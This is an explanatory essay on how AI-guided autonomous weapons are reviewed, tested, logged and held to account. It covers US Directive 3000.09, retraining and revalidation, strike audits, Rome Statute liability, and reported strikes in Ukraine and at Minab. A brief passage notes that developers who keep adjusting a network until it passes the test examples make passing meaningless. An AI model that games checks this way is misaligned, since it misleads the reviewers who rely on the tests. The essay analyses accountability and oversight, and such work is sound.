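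Scenes can be difficult for different reasons. Fog can make it hard to see whether a family is at home, but that question has a correct answer, so testers can mark the drone's answer. Other scenes are difficult because officers disagree even after they have seen every fact, so testers can't mark the drone's verdict as right or wrong. Testers could still measure the difficulty of those scenes by how much the officers disagree, and check that the drone refers the most disputed ones to a person.

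### American practice

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which doesn't ban them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Pentagon (now the Department of War) issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The department lists among the directive's requirements that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that a weapon have performed reliably and effectively under realistic conditions.

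Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. In the 2023 text, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. This senior review is in addition to the ordinary legal review. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, but the searching drone would not be. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

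The procedure looks demanding on paper. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 11 requirements in the senior review beyond legal, safety and ethical compliance. It also reported that no part of the department had tried to pass this review, so the review's ability to stop a bad weapon was untested. The lack of attempts is weak evidence of rigour, though the article took it as perhaps the strongest. Developers may have been deterred, but they may also have had no such weapon ready, or have kept an operator in the design to stay outside the rule.

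The 2023 revision left this structure in place. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the approval requirements had not changed and that a new working group would assemble the papers for the senior reviewers. Another official, quoted by DoD ManTech, called the update "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive has never clearly defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. The vagueness is useful in practice because a commander may need closer control over a drone in a city than over a torpedo at sea. But a tester can't fail a weapon for allowing too little human judgment unless someone has specified how much that weapon requires.

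The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, so its legal reviews of weapons fulfil a treaty obligation. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry them out during procurement. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the phrase "appropriate human oversight" from a November 2024 British policy, and "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" from wider doctrine. An engineer could not work out what to build from either "meaningful control" or "appropriate judgment", though the first may sound stricter.

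An army could make either phrase measurable in exercises. It might send the drone towards 100 wrecked launchers, without telling the commander which launchers are wrecks, and count how often she calls the drone back in time. If she stops it only 20 times, she has little control over this particular mistake, even if the system was designed to give her control.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the secretary of war 90 days to issue an update to the directive and required a review every year afterwards. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 edition is the latest that outsiders can examine.

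A week after the order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the secretary to raise concerns about a rapid rewrite. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if it fielded weapons sooner, compressed testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Annual revision is sensible for a technology that changes this quickly, as long as the revisions aren't used to shorten testing.

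The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the existing review process into law and require supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. Testers would have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", which addresses the problem of the pipes on the trucks. The bill gives this job to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

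The Pentagon meanwhile wants to field autonomous weapons quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and other uncrewed systems, with an initial capability by October 2027. The Pentagon has also begun to insist that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, the department took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive action against it. Removing suppliers' restrictions leaves the state's reviewers with more problems to catch, although those restrictions were never a substitute for legal review.

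The revision could also change which systems need a review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still apply the directive to the drone or missile that delivers the force, although the software directing it may soon choose the targets. A command program might pick out the launcher and send a drone that can only fly to coordinates. Reviewers who examined the drone alone would find no autonomous targeting. Extending the definition to any software that selects and attacks targets without further human action would close this gap, but would still exclude a program that waits for an officer's approval, however brief.

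### When an update needs a new review

A reviewer approves a particular version of a weapon. The ICRC requires a new review after any modification that alters the weapon's function or effects, including machine learning that changes how it selects or attacks targets. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires another senior review for a variant of a weapon that has already passed one if the variant's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the intended use fundamentally changes.

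The size of a software change is a poor guide to its effect. Engineers might retrain the drone's recognition network on 200 pictures of a new type of launcher. Nobody intended to change how it treats trucks, but training adjusts the whole network, and the updated drone may start attacking a kind of truck that the old one left alone. The reviewer can't rule this out by reading a description of the update. She could apply rules like these:

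| Change | What should follow |
|---|---|
| New map display for the operator | Check that it hides nothing the commander needs |
| Retrained recognition network | Repeat the recognition trials on fresh examples, then review the results |
| New method of counting people | Repeat the counting trials and review the conditions of use |
| New type of target, or first use in a city | Full legal review, even if the software is the same |
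| Enemy begins disguising trucks as launchers | Suspend use where there are trucks until new tests are complete |

If a network is retrained once a month, showing a failure rate below 0.1% after every update would take about 36,000 fresh trials a year. Engineers can save some effort by running the old and new versions on the same examples and checking the cases where they differ, which will expose many new faults. But if the developers keep adjusting the network until it passes those examples, passing them is no longer evidence of how it will handle trucks it hasn't seen.

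Anderson and colleagues expect weapons to become autonomous through a series of small steps, with little difference between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one. A weapon's failure rate can also grow through small updates. If the drone begins by mistakenly attacking 0.5% of trucks and each of ten updates adds 0.1 percentage points, no single update looks serious, but the final version makes three times as many mistakes. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the version the lawyers last approved, as well as with its immediate predecessor.

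Review and testing before a mission cannot establish how a drone that keeps learning in flight will behave when it attacks, because its behaviour can change after take-off. An army can instead keep the software fixed during the mission, then use the data collected to retrain the network and test it before the next one.

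## Records and investigation after an attack

The flight data that an army keeps for retraining its drones can also help it investigate a strike. Suppose the drone sent out at noon reaches the apartment block at half past three, and its missile kills eight residents. An investigator who arrives the next morning finds a crater, eight bodies and a launcher with a broken axle. She may not be able to tell from the wreckage alone whether the axle broke before the missile hit, and she certainly can't tell whether the drone had counted eight people or none, or whether the commander still thought the launcher could fire.

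These details matter because both the proportionality rule and double effect concern the attack as it looked beforehand. To apply the law, an investigator has to reconstruct what the attackers knew and what harm and advantage they could have expected. Double effect also requires finding out what they were trying to achieve. The judges who condemned the shelling of the Sarajevo football match could skip much of this work, because the shelling was unlawful under both explanations they considered. The strike on the launcher may have been lawful if the commander had good reason to think it was about to fire, but not if she knew it was a wreck.

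### What to record

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether children were visible in the yard before the strike | Who was indoors |
| Harm estimate, with its uncertainty | Whether "3" meant three people at home or a 30% chance of ten | Whether analysts ignored better information |
| Military advantage claimed, by whom and when | Who reported that the launcher was about to fire | Whether that person believed it |
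| Limits in force | Whether the drone stayed within its orders | Whether the limits were defensible |
| Options rejected | Whether the commander knew that a smaller warhead would do | Options that nobody considered |
| Software version and settings | How the same program responds to the saved data | How it responded to data that nobody saved |

An investigator needs to know the system's version and have its sensor data because accuracy can change with each update and with the weather. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data on Maven, a US decision-support system that helps identify targets. Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. An investigator could not assume that these figures applied to a later version.

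A drone that explodes on its target usually destroys its log. The army can keep copies of the software, orders and limits at its base, and a drone with a radio link can send back its last images. If the enemy jams the link, engineers can only run the saved software on a reconstruction of the scene, which shows how the drone probably behaved.

The unit that ordered the strike may also want to edit the record. To guard against this, its computers could immediately send an outside body a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. Comparing the codes would expose tampering after the strike but not a false entry made before it.

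### An honest log and a dishonest one

A log might contain the entry "Launcher about to fire. Expected deaths: 8. Limit: 10. Approved." An honest commander could have produced this entry. The officer who reports a stored launcher as about to fire, which raises Judge B's limit from five deaths to ten, could have produced it too. The commander who wants people in the block dead would leave the same entry if the launcher really was about to fire.

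The log therefore shows that the program compared eight with ten correctly, but not why anyone wanted the strike or whether they valued the target honestly. To investigate those questions for a single strike, the investigator needs other evidence, such as the footage the officer had seen, her messages and her colleagues' accounts.

Records of many decisions can reveal a pattern of dishonest valuation. Suppose an officer assesses 200 launchers, half with estimates of one to five civilian deaths and half with estimates of six to ten. She reports that 30 launchers in the first group and 75 in the second are about to fire. The number of neighbours at home should not affect whether a launcher is about to fire, so she may be adjusting her reports to get strikes approved. The pattern could also have an innocent explanation, such as crews moving closer to housing just before they fire. The auditor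 could check by asking other officers to assess the same footage without seeing the harm estimates.

This audit needs records of refused strikes as well as completed ones. Under Judge B's limits, the program blocks any strike on a launcher with an estimate of six to ten deaths unless the entry is "about to fire". Every completed strike in that range will therefore have that entry, whether or not the officer is honest.

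### Predicted and counted deaths in 200 strikes

An audit of many strikes can also test the harm estimates. In an invented example, analysts predicted 100 civilian deaths across 200 strikes, and investigators later counted 260.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 260 deaths. As a rough check, the auditor can treat each strike as having a 5% chance of killing ten people, which gives the predicted average of half a death per strike. About ten of the 200 strikes should then be fatal. The chance of 26 or more fatal strikes, the number needed to kill 260 people, is about one in 100,000. But one missile that hit a crowded shelter and killed 160 people could produce the same total even if the other estimates were accurate, so the auditor needs to see how the deaths are distributed across the strikes.

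| Deaths predicted for each strike | Strikes | Total predicted | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0 | 130 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All strikes | 200 | 100 | 260 |

Strikes that analysts expected to kill nobody account for 130 of the 160 additional deaths. The analysts probably missed people or misidentified targets, and a better blast model would not fix either error. Multiplying every estimate by 2.6 would correct the total but leave every row wrong, and the estimates of zero would still be zero.

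These totals cannot show whether any single attack was lawful. Two strikes, each estimated to kill one person, may each have killed nine, the first because a family came home unexpectedly and the second because an analyst ignored footage of a family. The totals also leave out military advantage, so even perfectly calibrated estimates would not show that the strikes were proportionate.

Before the audit, a commander might reasonably have relied on an estimate of zero deaths. Once she knows the results, she should expect about one death from a strike with that estimate, unless something has changed. An army that checks only after all 200 strikes will learn this late, because at the same rate the first 50 would already have caused 65 deaths against a predicted 25.

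### What the Rome Statute requires

A violation of the proportionality rule is not automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In wars between states, the Statute also criminalizes launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. The threshold in Additional Protocol I is only "excessive". The word "clearly" makes a conviction unlikely when reasonable commanders disagree, for example about whether eight civilian deaths are excessive for destroying a launcher that is about to fire.

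The general rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the ICC's appeals judges interpreted "will occur" as virtual certainty, so knowing that there is a risk is not enough. This definition of intent is broader than the one in double effect. A tactical commander who is certain that the residents will die intends their deaths under the statute, even though they are a side effect. But she has not directed an attack against civilians, because her target is the launcher.

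The court's *Elements of Crimes*, which helps judges interpret the statute, requires that a person accused of the crime of excessive harm made the value judgement personally. Judges evaluate that judgement on the information the accused had. The record of the claimed advantage could therefore protect an honest commander or help convict one who falsified it. A commander who checked only that eight deaths were within the limit may never have made a value judgement. The person who set the limit did make one, but perhaps before the launcher broke down.

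### When nobody meant the harm

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that criminal law leaves a gap because it requires human intent tied to a specific attack. A commander who launches a weapon that kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is therefore unlikely to face prosecution. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, argues more briefly that the machine has no guilty mind to punish. It adds that the person who decided to use the weapon may be culpable, but that blaming them can seem unfair if the machine behaved unpredictably.

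The same gap exists for human attackers. A pilot who bombs a school after honestly mistaking it for a military target commits neither of these crimes under the Rome Statute. Autonomous weapons could widen the gap because there may be nobody watching when a drone attacks. A pilot near the school might notice the children, and continuing the attack would then be a crime.

One reply is to punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Suppose the 130 deaths in the first row of the table came from 13 strikes that each killed ten people. A commander who has seen the results knows that a strike with an estimate of zero has about an 11% chance of killing ten. If she orders 50 more such strikes, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one will kill ten people. But the chance for each strike is still only 11%, which is far from virtual certainty, so she has probably not committed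 the Rome Statute's crime of excessive harm unless judges treat the 50 strikes as one attack. A court that accepted recklessness, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did for attacks on civilians, could convict her more easily. Recklessness does not cover a fault that nobody had reason to suspect.

Command responsibility under Article 28 makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, but someone under her command must still have committed a crime. A drone can't commit one, so a software error alone would not make her liable under the article. It could cover a colonel who ignored reports that one of his officers was sending drones against wrecks beside full apartment blocks.

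A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation, where appropriate, if it violates the rules. Residents might therefore have a basis for compensation even if they could never identify a guilty engineer or officer. But somebody must show that the state broke a rule, for example by failing to take feasible precautions, and an unforeseeable malfunction might not be a violation. There may also be no court with jurisdiction over the state. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a treaty with enforceable obligations for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Company liability would also be useful where a manufacturer concealed a known fault.

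### The test near Bakhmut

The first reported killings by fully autonomous drones in Ukraine come from one man's account. On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the drone company Aero Center. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes the source only as a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut in a test two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

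AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy, the company's head, said there was no video feed or other connection to the drones and that his company had not repeated the test. Particle News reports that later reconnaissance found the dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. Outsiders can therefore establish only that Kokhanovskyy described such a test. They have to infer from the reconnaissance that the drones selected and killed these soldiers. Small Wars Journal adds the qualification "if true".

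If his account is accurate, the deaths were not necessarily unlawful, since enemy soldiers are legitimate targets. The instruction to destroy everything is more worrying, because it could be lawful only if the attackers had good grounds to think there were no civilians in the area and that the drones would not attack soldiers who were surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A record made before launch could show what the attackers knew about the area, but without images from the drones, nobody can check whether the soldiers were still fighting.

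### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence from Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones attacked a gas station on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The *New York Times* reported on 24 August that an experimental AI system had guided the drone that killed them. According to Meduza's summary of the article, *NYT* (2026), the conclusion rests on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from the attack and from similar drones.

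The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas to contact an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian officials said its computer was unencrypted, so experts could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code showing what kinds of target it could recognise. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the *New York Times* article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one.

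This is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone when it exploded. Its intended target is less certain. Experts think that an operator programmed the flight to the gas station and that the drone was meant to choose a final target there, such as propane tanks. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts "believe" these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, a navigation failure killed them, and the drone did not choose them as targets.

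Later summaries have already obscured who chose the target. An AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), describes the drone as "independently" selecting the gas station, although the reporting attributes that choice to a person. An investigator who relied on the entry would overlook the person who chose the gas station, whose decision matters most.

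Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators chose a category of target rather than a specific victim. But a prosecutor could start with the choice of the gas station. It was a civilian object unless it qualified as a military objective, perhaps because it supplied Ukrainian forces. If whoever chose it knew it was civilian, directing the attack there was a crime under the Rome Statute, whatever the drone did on arrival. If it was a lawful target, the prosecutor would have to prove that whoever chose it knew the attack would cause clearly excessive harm, and an unexpected crash would be a strong defence. Because Ukraine has joined the ICC, the court can try Russians for war crimes committed there, but it would first have to get them into custody.

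The wreckage contains the code and the route, which can help answer some of these questions. It cannot show why somebody chose the gas station or how many people they expected to be there. If anyone recorded that information, Russia would hold the records.

### The investigation of the Minab school strike

An official investigation involving AI-supported targeting, into the American attack on the school in Minab on 28 February, was still unpublished in late October 2026. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported that US military investigators had provisionally found American forces responsible. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base, and Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence.

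The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. A general from outside Central Command, which had carried out the strike, led the review. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, he submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. The review was less independent because the command under investigation could delay the findings. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the review would not be published until after 3 November.

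Outsiders still established a good deal. The research group Airwars documented victims' names and ages, as described in its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people for its wider report on Iran and examined satellite images, photographs and video. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not simply missed the base next door. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information.

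The mission also found that the United States had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, 2026). It concluded that the attackers were aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Anzalone (*UN Report*, 2026) quotes the mission's reasoning that recklessness satisfies the requirement of acting "wilfully".

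This finding applies the recklessness reply to a real attack, but it is not a conviction. The mission's conclusions are not binding, and it needed only "reasonable grounds to believe", which the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran describes as the usual standard for UN investigations. A criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt against a particular person, whereas the finding concerns "the US". The mission also called for full reparations, which a state can owe even if no court convicts anyone.

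Internal records could show who knew about the risk. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's targeting software. In a letter to the defence secretary, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list for years after American intelligence warned that it should come off.

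The role of AI is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. Both could be right. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, mentions only AI, but according to the article's summary, officials involved in the review also blamed old intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts.

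If the school had been on the list for years, Maven probably did not create the database error, but it may have helped turn that error into a strike. Amnesty International wants investigators to examine how AI may have contributed to the intelligence, the targeting decisions and the precautions. To examine Maven's role, they would need the version in use, the data it received and a copy of what officers saw. According to The Decoder, the military missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school. If Maven displayed the note and an officer dismissed it, investigators should question the officer. If Maven never displayed it, they should also question the people who designed the system and approved it for use.
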